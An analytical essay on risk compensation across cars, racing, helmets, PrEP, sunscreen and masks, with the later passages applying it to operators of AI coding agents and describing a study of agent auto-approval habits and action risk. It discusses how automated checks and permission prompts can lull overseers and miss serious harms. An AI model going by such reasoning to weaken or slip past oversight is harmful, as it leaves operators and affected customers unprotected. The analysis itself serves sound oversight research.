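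Kahane and Dang could not explain the remaining increase. Some people may still have been using the brakes incorrectly, or drivers who could now steer while braking may have turned too sharply on a slippery road and started to skid. Fatal run-off-road crashes were 34% more common on wet, snowy or icy roads. Drivers going too fast because the brakes feel safe would also produce this pattern, but the experiments on ordinary drivers give little support to that explanation.

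Most crashes are not fatal, and anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans. In wet or icy conditions, cars with the brakes caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found a smaller benefit, about 3% fewer accidents overall, and an increase among older drivers. Such age differences suggest that some people had trouble using the brakes, which is a different problem from taking more risks because of them.

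The crash statistics could hide real compensation. Kahane and Dang compared crashes that anti-lock brakes might affect with a control group of crashes that they should not affect. This allows for differences in how much people drive, but if drivers with better brakes became more careless in every situation, both groups of crashes could rise together and the comparison would miss it. GDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study by German insurers, has the same weakness. It compares the types of accidents in cars with and without automatic emergency braking, blind-spot detection and lane-keeping systems. Since an accident database contains no accidents that the systems prevented, GDV looks for shifts from one type to another, which a general rise in carelessness might not cause.

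Electronic stability control had a much larger effect on deaths. When a car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. According to NHTSA, it reduced involvement in fatal crashes by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks and vans. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks and vans.

NHTSA also reports that drivers are often unaware that stability control has intervened. This fits Hedlund's visibility condition but doesn't prove that visibility made the difference, because the two systems do different jobs. Anti-lock brakes help a driver who is already braking, while stability control can correct a skid that anti-lock brakes do not. Perhaps drivers would have compensated little for stability control even if a clear signal had accompanied every intervention.

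### Racing drivers

Compensation is easier to see in motor racing, because drivers compete on the same tracks under the same rules and officials record their crashes. Racing drivers also know their equipment well and can gain a lot from a small increase in speed.

*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing organisation, became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1972 and 1993. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports that accidents rose but injuries fell. The more reckless driving therefore offset only part of the safety benefit.

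Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. He estimated that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. If recklessness corresponds to exposure in the developer's model, the elasticity is at most about 0.38, so total harm to drivers should still fall. Together, a head-and-neck restraint, energy-absorbing track barriers and a safer car increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

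The harm to other people may be greater. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races before and after a major safety rule. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, who refuel and repair the cars. The restraint protects neither group, just as automatic backups that protect only the developer don't protect the shop's customers.

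Comparing crashes before and after one rule can mislead, because other changes in cars, tracks or drivers around the same time could also have affected the number of crashes. Sobel and Nesbit's study covers a longer period, which helps, but the cars and the rewards for winning also changed over those two decades.

Formula One drivers offset safety improvements much more during the sport's most dangerous years. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more to changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened, the opposite of what Elvik's rule would suggest and of what happened in the Oslo taxis. Racing drivers may be unusual because they think about crashes all the time, whereas a taxi driver might forget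 that the car has an airbag.

The price model could explain the difference between Formula One and NASCAR, since it predicts the largest offsets where the danger is greatest. Formula One drivers in the 1960s faced a very high chance of dying. NASCAR drivers were probably already closer to the limits of their cars and had less room to take more risk. This explanation is a guess, because there are only two sports to compare and the methods differed.

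### Cars that steer themselves some of the time

Seat belts and anti-lock brakes are fixed features, but drivers can turn partial automation on or off at any moment. It keeps the car at a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and steers it to stay in its lane. The driver is still supposed to watch the road throughout, much as an operator who turns on auto mode remains responsible for the agent's work.

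For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers and filmed them driving. Ten drivers had a car that could control both speed and steering, and the other ten had one that could control only speed. At first, the drivers with automatic steering behaved much the same with the system on as when driving manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement with the system on, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

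Ten drivers is a small group, and drivers can take both hands off the wheel without crashing. The drivers also chose when to use the system, and some may have turned it on because they wanted to use their phone or because the road was empty. If so, the automation did not cause all of the distraction that occurred while it was on. But those choices would not easily explain why the distraction grew so much over the month.

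Much of this is automation complacency, but picking up a phone is closer to risk compensation, since the driver adds a risky activity they might otherwise have avoided. An operator might similarly start a second agent instead of reading what the first one is doing. In both cases, a week-long trial could miss most of the change.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with warnings, which usually begin as a message and become louder or more urgent if the driver does not respond. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a study of these warnings in which 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on and triggered nearly 4,000 warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks went by. But the drivers also learned what would satisfy the system,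 and fitted other activities around the warnings. A person can nudge the steering wheel every so often without paying much attention to the road.

The number of warnings that escalate is therefore a poor measure of attention. A carmaker who looked only at that number would think the drivers were becoming more careful. Permission prompts could have the same problem once approval fatigue sets in.

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, also examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models with partial automation. In 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. Inattention may cancel a real benefit, or there may be little benefit to cancel, because people use partial automation mainly on motorways, which are already among the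 safest roads. Crash records alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

None of these researchers measured whether drivers took more dangerous trips, which would be the closest equivalent to giving an agent a riskier task. Some evidence suggests that drivers travel more. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles on Vehicle Miles Travelled in California* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) compared electric-car owners with similar owners whose cars lacked partial automation, and found that those with automation drove several thousand more miles a year. Feeling safer may not explain the difference, since people who expect to drive long distances may be more likely to buy the feature, and drivers may travel more because the trips are less tiring. Still, crashes per mile would not capture an increase in driving. If a system made each mile 10% safer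 and people drove 20% more miles, the number of crashes would rise by 8%.

### Speed limiters that drivers can override

A speed limiter reduces the driver's freedom, but many designs let the driver override it. Intelligent speed adaptation, for example, identifies the local speed limit and stops the car from accelerating beyond it unless the driver overrides the system. The driver, who most wants to go faster, therefore makes the final decision, as the operator does with a safety dial.

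Lai, Hjälmdahl and colleagues (2010), in *The long-term effect of intelligent speed adaptation on driver behaviour*, report on British trials in which 79 people drove cars fitted with intelligent speed adaptation. They drove for about a month without the system, four months with it, and another month without it. While the system was on, they exceeded the limit less, and the highest speeds became much rarer. But they tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and the drivers who would have gained the most safety from it overrode it most.

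Suppose 20% of drivers do 60% of all dangerous speeding. If those drivers always override the limiter and everyone else always obeys it, 80% of drivers will use the limiter, but it will prevent only 40% of dangerous speeding, half of what the rate of use suggests.

Drivers who override the limiter do so because it stops them from doing something they want to do. This differs from risk compensation, in which drivers take more risks because they feel protected. Operators who switch to bypass mode out of impatience may be similar. If they also have the most dangerous tasks, counting how many people keep the automatic check on will overstate how much harm it prevents.

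New cars in the European Union have had to include some form of intelligent speed assistance since July 2024. Drivers who want to speed can override it or turn it off on every trip, but it comes back on the next time they start the car, even if they forget about it. Many manufacturers chose a version that only warns the driver, so results from the British trials may not apply to these cars.

### Why some offsets are larger than others

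Riskier driving offset the safety gains most among racing drivers, who know exactly what protects them and win by taking risks. This effect was harder to find among ordinary drivers with seat belts or anti-lock brakes, who gain little from driving more dangerously and may hardly notice the protection. Taxi drivers were in between, since they learn how their brakes perform over long hours of driving, and driving faster can earn them another fare.

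A developer who uses auto mode every day and has a backlog of live migrations is more like the taxi driver than like a commuter wearing a seat belt. If the evidence from cars carries over, this developer should compensate more than an occasional user, though probably not enough to cancel the whole benefit.

The developer has more freedom to add risk than any of these drivers. A driver with better brakes can go somewhat faster, but other cars, bends and speed limits restrict how much risk they can add on the same trip. The developer can switch an agent from a test database to the live one in a single step, and a mistake there might do hundreds of times as much damage. Even a small change in which tasks people hand over could therefore matter more than a large change in how fast they drive.

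## Did helmets and medical protection make people take more risks?

A bicycle helmet can reduce injury in a crash but doesn't prevent the crash. If Elvik is right that people compensate less for measures that soften accidents than for measures that prevent them, helmets should change behaviour less than better brakes do. Yet people often cite helmets as an example of protection that makes people reckless, and some campaigners have used this argument to oppose helmet laws.

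### A helmet in the laboratory

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) randomly assigned 80 people to wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. To justify the headgear, they told participants that an eye tracker would follow their gaze during a computer game, but the tracker recorded nothing.

In the game, each press of a button inflated an on-screen balloon and added pretend money. The player could bank the money at any point, but lost that round's earnings if the balloon burst first. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40.4 presses, compared with 31.1 for people in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences.

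Wearing a helmet doesn't make it safer to inflate a cartoon balloon, so the price model would predict no difference in risk-taking. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them more willing to take risks of any kind. If operators of AI agents reacted the same way, a check that guards only the database could lead the developer to take more risks with customer emails too.

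However, both groups were too cautious, and the extra presses brought the people in helmets closer to the best strategy. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, so someone who planned to stop at n presses could expect to earn n × (1 − n/128), which is highest at 64. A plan to stop at 31 earns about 23.5 units per balloon on average, and a plan to stop at 40 earns 27.5.

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen point out that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and spent some time adjusting each person's headgear, so they could have unintentionally conveyed their expectations. Gamble and Walker also did not report where they found their participants. If these were students at the same university, some may have known about Walker's well-publicised research on helmets. The questionnaire result is also odd, because the scale is meant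 to measure a stable personality trait, yet the helmet seemed to affect scores on it more than it affected risk-taking in the game.

In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, a German team (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019) tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different gamble. Each player chose repeatedly between a risky option, which paid 11 cents or nothing, and a safer one, such as 6 cents or 5. Every option paid 5.5 cents on average. The helmet group did not take more risks overall. But they chose the risky option about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the control group tended to avoid it when the alternative was very safe. With the safest alternative, the helmet group chose the risky option 49% of the time and the control group 26%.

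Schmidt and colleagues also recorded the brain's electrical activity, and found that people wearing helmets showed less of a rhythm that they associate with cognitive control. This activity did not predict how often a person chose the risky option, and people in helmets did not report feeling safer. The helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet over the electrodes, while the control group wore only the electrodes, so discomfort or distraction might have made the helmet group attend less to the odds.

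Related experiments give more reason for doubt. Psychologists had reported that reminders of God make people take more risks, supposedly because they expect divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two attempts to repeat those experiments, with 1,104 people in total and with methods and analyses the researchers registered beforehand, and neither reproduced the effect. This doesn't refute the helmet result, but two small helmet experiments with conflicting results are a poor basis for expecting protection to make people bolder in general.

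### What cyclists do on the road

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from Walker's laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker cycled with and without a helmet and found that motorists passed closer when he wore it. Because this second study measured drivers' behaviour, it cannot show whether a helmet makes the cyclist take more risks.

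The question is less settled than the count of eighteen to two makes it look. Sixteen of the 23 studies used surveys or crash records, mostly to compare people who wore helmets with people who did not. Some of the risks had little to do with cycling. In one survey, schoolchildren answered questions about smoking, drinking, bullying and skipping school.

Only three studies, all Norwegian, compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one, while those not used to helmets rode at about the same speed either way. The researchers thought this supported risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted the study as not supporting it, because slowing down after taking a helmet off is not the same as speeding up after putting one on.

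This seems too strict. In the price model, anyone who takes more risk when they gain protection should take less when they lose it. But regular helmet wearers may also slow down without one because riding bareheaded feels strange, and people new to helmets didn't speed up at all when they wore one. In a later experiment, the Norwegian researchers gave such people time to get used to a helmet, and they still didn't slow down when they took it off. If operators behaved like these cyclists, those who had used an automatic check for a year might become more careful when they lost it, but newcomers might not become bolder when they gained it.

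Cyclists can also take risks in their choice of road, which is closer than speed to an operator's choice of task. In New South Wales, Bambach and colleagues studied the records of 6,745 cyclists injured in collisions with motor vehicles. Those wearing helmets were less likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed traffic signals, but more likely to have been on roads with high speed limits and less likely to have been in a bike lane. In New York, by contrast, injured cyclists with helmets were more likely to have been in a bike lane when there was one. Perhaps the Australian helmet wearers included more long-distance commuters, who need the main roads with or without a helmet.

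*An Investigation into Helmet Use, Perceptions of Sports-Related Concussion* found that many competitive cyclists believe helmets protect them from concussion, though there is little good evidence that they do. These cyclists misjudge their protection, like the developer who thinks a check stops 90% of the harm when it stops 10%. The survey did not measure whether this belief changed how they rode.

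### Who chooses to wear a helmet?

People who buy helmets differ from people who don't, and this can hide risk compensation completely. Suppose half of all cyclists are cautious and ride at 15 km/h without a helmet, while the other half are bold and ride at 20 km/h without one. Wearing a helmet makes each cyclist ride 2 km/h faster. If 80% of the cautious cyclists and 20% of the bold ones wear helmets, the average speed is 18 km/h for people with helmets and 19 km/h for people without. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that helmets slow people down.

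The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If bold cyclists are more likely to wear helmets because they know they are taking risks, helmet wearers will look reckless even if helmets don't change how people ride. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* mentions a study in which cyclists who always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who did not wear one. Without knowing how they rode before they started wearing helmets, we can't tell whether the helmet or the risk-taking came first.

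Ten of the studies that Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed found that helmet wearers behaved more safely. Those findings don't justify concluding that helmets make people careful, and concluding that nobody compensates by taking more risks would be nearly as mistaken.

A law that makes nearly everyone wear a helmet reduces the problem, because many of the new wearers would not have chosen to wear one. When New South Wales introduced such a law, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77% in a year. Cyclists' compliance with traffic rules also rose slightly. The law may have hidden some increase in recklessness by putting careless riders off cycling, but a large increase would probably have been visible. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review, reports that helmets tend to appear more protective against head injuries in places where they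 are compulsory. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that riders cancel out much of the protection by taking more risks.

Ski researchers have used a method similar to Peltzman's comparison of people inside and outside cars. A helmet cannot protect a skier's knee, so if helmets make people ski more dangerously, wearers should suffer worse injuries below the neck. *The effect of helmet use on injury severity and crash circumstances* (Hagel, Pless and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 3,295 skiers and snowboarders who had hurt their arms, legs or trunk at 19 resorts in Quebec.

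After Hagel and colleagues accounted for experience, skill and other differences, helmet wearers' odds of having been injured in a jump, a possible sign of risk-taking, were 19% higher than those of similar people without helmets. Without those adjustments, the odds were 86% higher. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure ran from 23% lower odds to 83% higher, so there may have been no difference or quite a large one. Helmet wearers did not have clearly worse injuries, and were not clearly more likely to have been on a harder run than usual.

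Everyone in the Quebec study was injured, so it could have missed a general rise in carelessness, as could the crash comparisons for anti-lock brakes. A French study, *Effect of Helmet Use on Traumatic Brain Injuries and Other Head Injuries* (2018), avoids this problem by also including uninjured skiers. Helmet wearers had 58% lower odds of a head injury other than a brain injury when the comparison group was uninjured skiers, but only 39% lower odds when it was people with injuries elsewhere on the body.

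Dividing 0.42 by 0.61 gives a rough estimate of 0.69, which suggests that helmet wearers' odds of hurting some other part of the body were about 30% lower than those of other skiers. A helmet can't cause that directly, so the wearers were probably more careful or were skiing in safer places. The comparison with uninjured skiers therefore counts the effect of the wearers' caution as protection from the helmet.

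Studies of helmets and skiing speed have had mixed results. In *Testing the risk compensation hypothesis for safety helmets in alpine skiing*, Scott, Buller and colleagues (2007) interviewed 1,779 adults at 34 North American resorts, and helmet wearers reported skiing more slowly and challenging themselves less. People don't judge their own speed very well, but *Factors Associated with the Perception of Speed among Recreational Skiers* measured it directly and found no significant effect of helmets, while men skied about 10 km/h faster than women. Shealy and colleagues had earlier measured average speeds of 46 km/h for helmet wearers and 41 km/h for other skiers. Better skiers are faster and more likely to wear a helmet, which could explain that difference.

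Looking at total injuries avoids having to compare people who wear helmets with people who don't. According to *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury*, Shealy and colleagues found that head injuries fell by 62% over 16 years in which helmet use rose from 8% to 84%. If a helmet prevents 60% of its wearer's head injuries, as one careful estimate suggests, that increase in use should have cut head injuries by about 48%. The actual fall was larger, so these figures show no sign that extra risk-taking offset the protection. However, *Impact Performance Comparison of Advanced Snow Sport Helmets with Dedicated Rotation-Damping Systems* states that the rate of head injuries in US snow sports did not change significantly as helmets spread. Doctors have become more alert to concussion over the same period, and the additional diagnoses could hide either a real improvement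 or some extra risk-taking, so injury totals can't show whether helmets made people take more risks either.

### A vaccine and a daily pill

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancers. Vaccination works best before people become sexually active, so many countries offer it at around 12. When the vaccine was introduced, some parents and campaigners worried that girls would feel protected and have sex earlier or with more partners.

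Families choose whether to accept the HPV vaccine, so, as with helmets, people who use the protection may already differ from those who don't. In a 2015 study of US insurance records, Jena and colleagues found that vaccinated girls had more sexually transmitted infections than unvaccinated girls. But this was already true before vaccination, and the gap did not widen afterwards. Comparing only infections after vaccination would have made the vaccine look like the cause.

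Smith and colleagues found a better comparison in Ontario, where girls born in 1994 or later could get the HPV vaccine free at school and slightly older girls could not. A girl born in January 1994 should otherwise be much like one born the month before. Among about 260,000 girls, the researchers found no increase in teenage pregnancies or other sexually transmitted infections from vaccination. They estimated a 4% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 19% reduction to a 14% increase. This is much stronger evidence against a large effect than any of the helmet studies provide.

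Hedlund's conditions may explain why. Girls receive the vaccine in a few injections, often years before they first have sex, and it has no effect they can notice afterwards. Few teenagers avoid sex for fear of getting cervical cancer decades later, so removing that fear should change their behavior little.

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, is much more likely to change behaviour. Users usually take a pill every day, which reminds them that they are protected. Many have used condoms mainly because they feared HIV, and would rather not use them.

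iPrEx, the first large trial among men who have sex with men, tested the drug well but is weak evidence about risk compensation, because participants had little reason to feel protected. In 2010, Grant and colleagues reported that 2,499 participants in six countries had received either the drug or a placebo, and that the drug group had 44% fewer infections. Both groups reported fewer partners and more condom use than before the trial, which seemed to show no compensation. But nobody knew who had the real drug or how well it worked, and everyone received regular counselling about safer sex.

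The British PROUD trial was more realistic, because its 544 participants knew what they were taking. Half could start PrEP immediately and the rest had to wait a year. McCormack and colleagues (2016) recorded three new HIV infections in the immediate group and 20 in the waiting group, a reduction of 86%. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups, but there was some sign of riskier behaviour. After a year, 21% of those on PrEP and 12% of those still waiting reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the past three months.

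The changes were clearer once more people used the drug outside such trials. Traeger and colleagues (2018) combined studies in which users knew they were taking PrEP, and found that the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher after they started taking it. Condom use fell in most of the studies that measured it. In Melbourne and Sydney, the share of gay and bisexual men with casual partners who always used condoms fell from 46% to 31% between 2013 and 2017, while PrEP use rose from 2% to 24%.

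Some of the increase in infections comes from PrEP users' regular check-ups, which detect infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Traeger and colleagues (2019) had earlier records for about half of the nearly 3,000 users in an Australian study. Among those users, the rate of sexually transmitted infections rose by 41% after they joined, but by only 12% once the researchers accounted for more frequent testing. An operator who adds a check to an agent may face a similar problem, because logging dangerous actions will make them look more common than before.

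In New South Wales, new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell 25%, from 295 in the year before a large PrEP programme to 221 in the year after it began recruiting. If PrEP cuts the risk of each encounter by 90%, users would need ten times as many risky encounters to cancel the benefit, and nothing in these studies suggests an increase that large.

PrEP is therefore probably the best medical example of risk compensation, and also a very successful protection. Its main downside is infections that the pill does not prevent but a condom might. For most people, a curable infection is a much smaller harm than HIV, and they also value sex without condoms. The trade would look worse if the protection didn't cover the more serious harm, for example if a check that stopped an agent from deleting test tables led the developer to let it email customers.

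### Sunscreen and the missing sunburn

Sunscreen resembles a safety dial because its strength is given as a number, the sun protection factor (SPF). An SPF of 30 means that, in the laboratory, it takes 30 times as much ultraviolet radiation to redden protected skin as bare skin.

In 1999, Autier and colleagues published a trial in which 87 young adults received either SPF 10 or SPF 30 sunscreen for their summer holidays. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. The SPF 30 group spent 72.6 hours in the sun on average, compared with 58.2 hours for the SPF 10 group, and sunbathed for about half an hour longer each day. The two groups had about the same amount of sunburn.

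People in the SPF 30 group did not know that their cream was stronger, so belief in stronger protection cannot explain the extra hours. They more likely stayed out longer because the stronger cream delayed sunburn, which prompts people to cover up or go indoors.

Autier, Doré and colleagues then ran a similar trial with 58 people, most of whom wore devices that measured their ultraviolet exposure (*Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, 2000). The SPF 30 group again sunbathed longer, a median of 3.0 hours a day against 2.4, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. It was largest among people who had no sunburn during the holiday, as we would expect if the others went indoors because they burned.

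*Is There Truly No Benefit with Sunscreen Use and Basal Cell Carcinoma?*, a 2012 review, also attributes the longer exposure to delayed sunburn. However, it describes participants in the European trials as having sunscreens with known SPF values, which obscures the fact that participants in Autier's trials did not know their sunscreen's SPF. This was the most informative feature of those trials, because the effects of belief and delayed sunburn would otherwise have been impossible to separate.

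Dupuy and colleagues (2005) tested the effect of belief more directly by changing the label. They gave holidaymakers at French seaside resorts either SPF 40 sunscreen labelled "high protection", the same sunscreen labelled "basic protection", or SPF 12 sunscreen labelled "basic protection". Any difference between the first two groups would come from what they believed about their sunscreen. They found no significant difference in sunbathing time among the three groups.

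Together, the trials favour delayed sunburn over belief in protection as the reason people stay out longer, but Dupuy's result fits neither explanation perfectly. If delayed sunburn keeps people outside, those with SPF 40 should have stayed longer than those with SPF 12, whatever the label. Perhaps a week at the seaside was too short to show a difference, or many participants went indoors for lunch or because of their children long before they burned. People might also respond to believing they are protected without caring much about the degree, which the trial could not test because it did not compare sunscreen with no sunscreen.

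The amount of protection lost depends on how often people stop because of the warning, which in this case is reddening skin. If everyone had stayed until their skin began to redden, the SPF 30 group would have stayed three times as long as the SPF 10 group and received the same burning dose. They stayed only 25% longer, so most trips to the beach must have ended for other reasons. If both creams had worked as they do in the laboratory, the SPF 30 group would have absorbed about 42% of the other group's burning dose, instead of the 33% expected if both groups had stayed equally long. The longer stays would therefore have offset about one eighth of the stronger cream's added protection.

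The similar amount of sunburn in the two groups suggests that the creams did not work so well in practice, where people usually apply a much thinner layer than laboratories do. Sunburn is also mainly a sign of exposure to ultraviolet B, the part of sunlight that burns skin most easily. Sunscreens of the 1990s often blocked less ultraviolet A, which penetrates deeper and also damages skin. Someone who used redness to decide when to leave the sun could therefore avoid burning but still receive more ultraviolet A.

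Operators also rely on small failures to decide when an agent is ready for harder work. Suppose an agent makes a visible slip, such as leaving a column empty, in one of every five test migrations, and the developer will hand over the live database after ten clean runs in a row. The chance that the next ten runs are all clean is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If an added check silently corrects nine out of ten of these slips, that chance rises to about 82%, and the developer will probably hand over the live database much sooner.

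This is fine if the check is just as good at stopping mistakes on the live database. But some mistakes matter only there, such as locking the orders table while customers are trying to pay. If the check misses those, the live migration is just as dangerous as before, and the developer has lost the evidence that used to make them keep the agent away from it. If the developer has forgotten that the check exists and thinks the agent has improved, this isn't strictly risk compensation, but it has the same effect on exposure. Telling the developer how strong the check is would only partly help, because they would still see one clean run after another.

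### Did masks bring people closer together?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and others worried that masks would give people a false sense of security and lead them to wash their hands less and stand closer together. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* notes that more than 160 governments later required or recommended face coverings, which gave researchers many chances to test whether this happened.

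Little evidence supported the worry that masks would make people wash their hands less. In a 2020 article in the *BMJ*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau discussed six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, in which researchers assigned some people to wear masks and also measured hand washing. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of the six, and in two of them the people assigned to masks reported washing their hands more.

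Results on masks and distancing are mixed. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* (2022) used video of streets in two Dutch cities and found no link between wearing a mask and standing too close to others. An order to wear masks in certain areas did not noticeably change distancing there. In Berlin, Seres and colleagues had an experimenter stand in queues outside shops, and people kept further away when the experimenter wore a mask. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that masks reduced distance, but concluded that the compensation was at best partial.

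The Berlin result may have little to do with feeling safe, since a mask could remind people of the virus, suggest that the wearer is ill, or show that the wearer wants space. Evans's measure allows for such cases, where a protection improves safety by more than its direct effect.

All of these researchers observed people who had already decided to go out. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data to study that decision. US states and counties introduced mask orders on different dates, so the researchers could compare places before and after. After an order took effect, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and visited some businesses more, especially restaurants, where they presumably took their masks off to eat.

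Officials may have introduced mask orders just as they were encouraging people to go out again, and statistical adjustments cannot fully rule this out. Yan and colleagues also could not say whether transmission rose or fell overall. But their study shows that the choice of measure could easily hide compensation. A street camera might record people keeping their distance without showing that more of them were on their way to restaurants. Similarly, measuring how carefully operators read an AI agent's permission prompts would not show whether they had begun to hand it live migrations.

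### Is risk compensation overstated?

Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argue that people keep citing risk compensation as an objection to new safety measures without good evidence that it will occur. They point to earlier fears about HPV vaccination, HIV prevention and bicycle helmets, and find that the predicted harm mostly did not appear. They think the idea of risk compensation may endanger public health more than the behaviour does, because it gives governments a reason to delay measures that work. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* similarly suggests that these fears may have slowed the adoption of protective measures during the pandemic.

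The history considerably strengthens this argument. The objection is easy to make, because almost any protection could in theory lead to carelessness, and people who dislike a measure for other reasons can use the objection to present their dislike as concern for safety. Some opponents of the HPV vaccine disapproved of teenage sex anyway, and some opponents of helmet laws wanted the freedom to ride without a helmet. Delay also does definite harm. If a vaccine prevents cancer and the feared change in behaviour is speculative, those who want to withhold the vaccine should have to produce the evidence.

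But much of the evidence against risk compensation comes from studies that could hardly have detected it. Participants in the placebo trial of PrEP didn't know whether they were protected. Many helmet studies compared people who already differed in their attitude to risk, and observations of distancing in the street didn't cover the decision to go there. Researchers sometimes did find changes in behavior when they studied people who knew about a protection and had something to gain from using it, as with condom use after PrEP and with racing drivers. A review that only counts the studies for and against compensation will tend to obscure these cases by grouping them with others where there was little reason to expect it.

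A protection can be worth having even if people compensate for it. PrEP users used condoms somewhat less, and HIV infections still fell sharply. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau are right that a possible offset is a bad reason to withhold a measure with a large expected benefit. But it isn't safe to assume the offset is zero, especially when the protection is weaker or leaves a more serious harm uncovered. The Ontario study answered well whether the HPV vaccine made people take more risks, because date of birth decided who was offered it. A software company could run a similar test more easily by giving a new check to a random half of its users first, then comparing which tasks the two halves give their agents.

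## What do operators do with the autonomy settings of AI agents?

A company that runs an AI agent can see which settings operators choose and what the agent then does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a detailed study based on such data. It combines Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish, with 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build Anthropic's models into their own products. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message.

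The researchers could not link API calls to one another, so they tracked operators' habits only in Claude Code and scored the risk of actions only on the API. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether the operators who loosened their settings also gave agents riskier work.

### How settings change with experience

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. These operators turned off the approval prompts before Anthropic's automatic check was available. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced that check, called auto mode, in late March.

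Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This would make sense for the shop's developer, who has little reason to interrupt in Manual mode because refusing a prompt stops the command.

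Still, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A later Anthropic study found that each message from the user set off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People therefore don't seem to have been watching mainly for danger. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but the published categories don't show how many.

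The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that individual users changed their habits. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Suppose one in five new users always auto-approves and the others never do. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the users who reach it, without anyone changing a setting.

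The agent's longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Turn length is a poor measure of a task's stakes, though, because deleting a live database might take a second and rebuilding a test one might take an hour.

### How risky the agents' actions were

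The researchers had Claude read each API call in context and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant that it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

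| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

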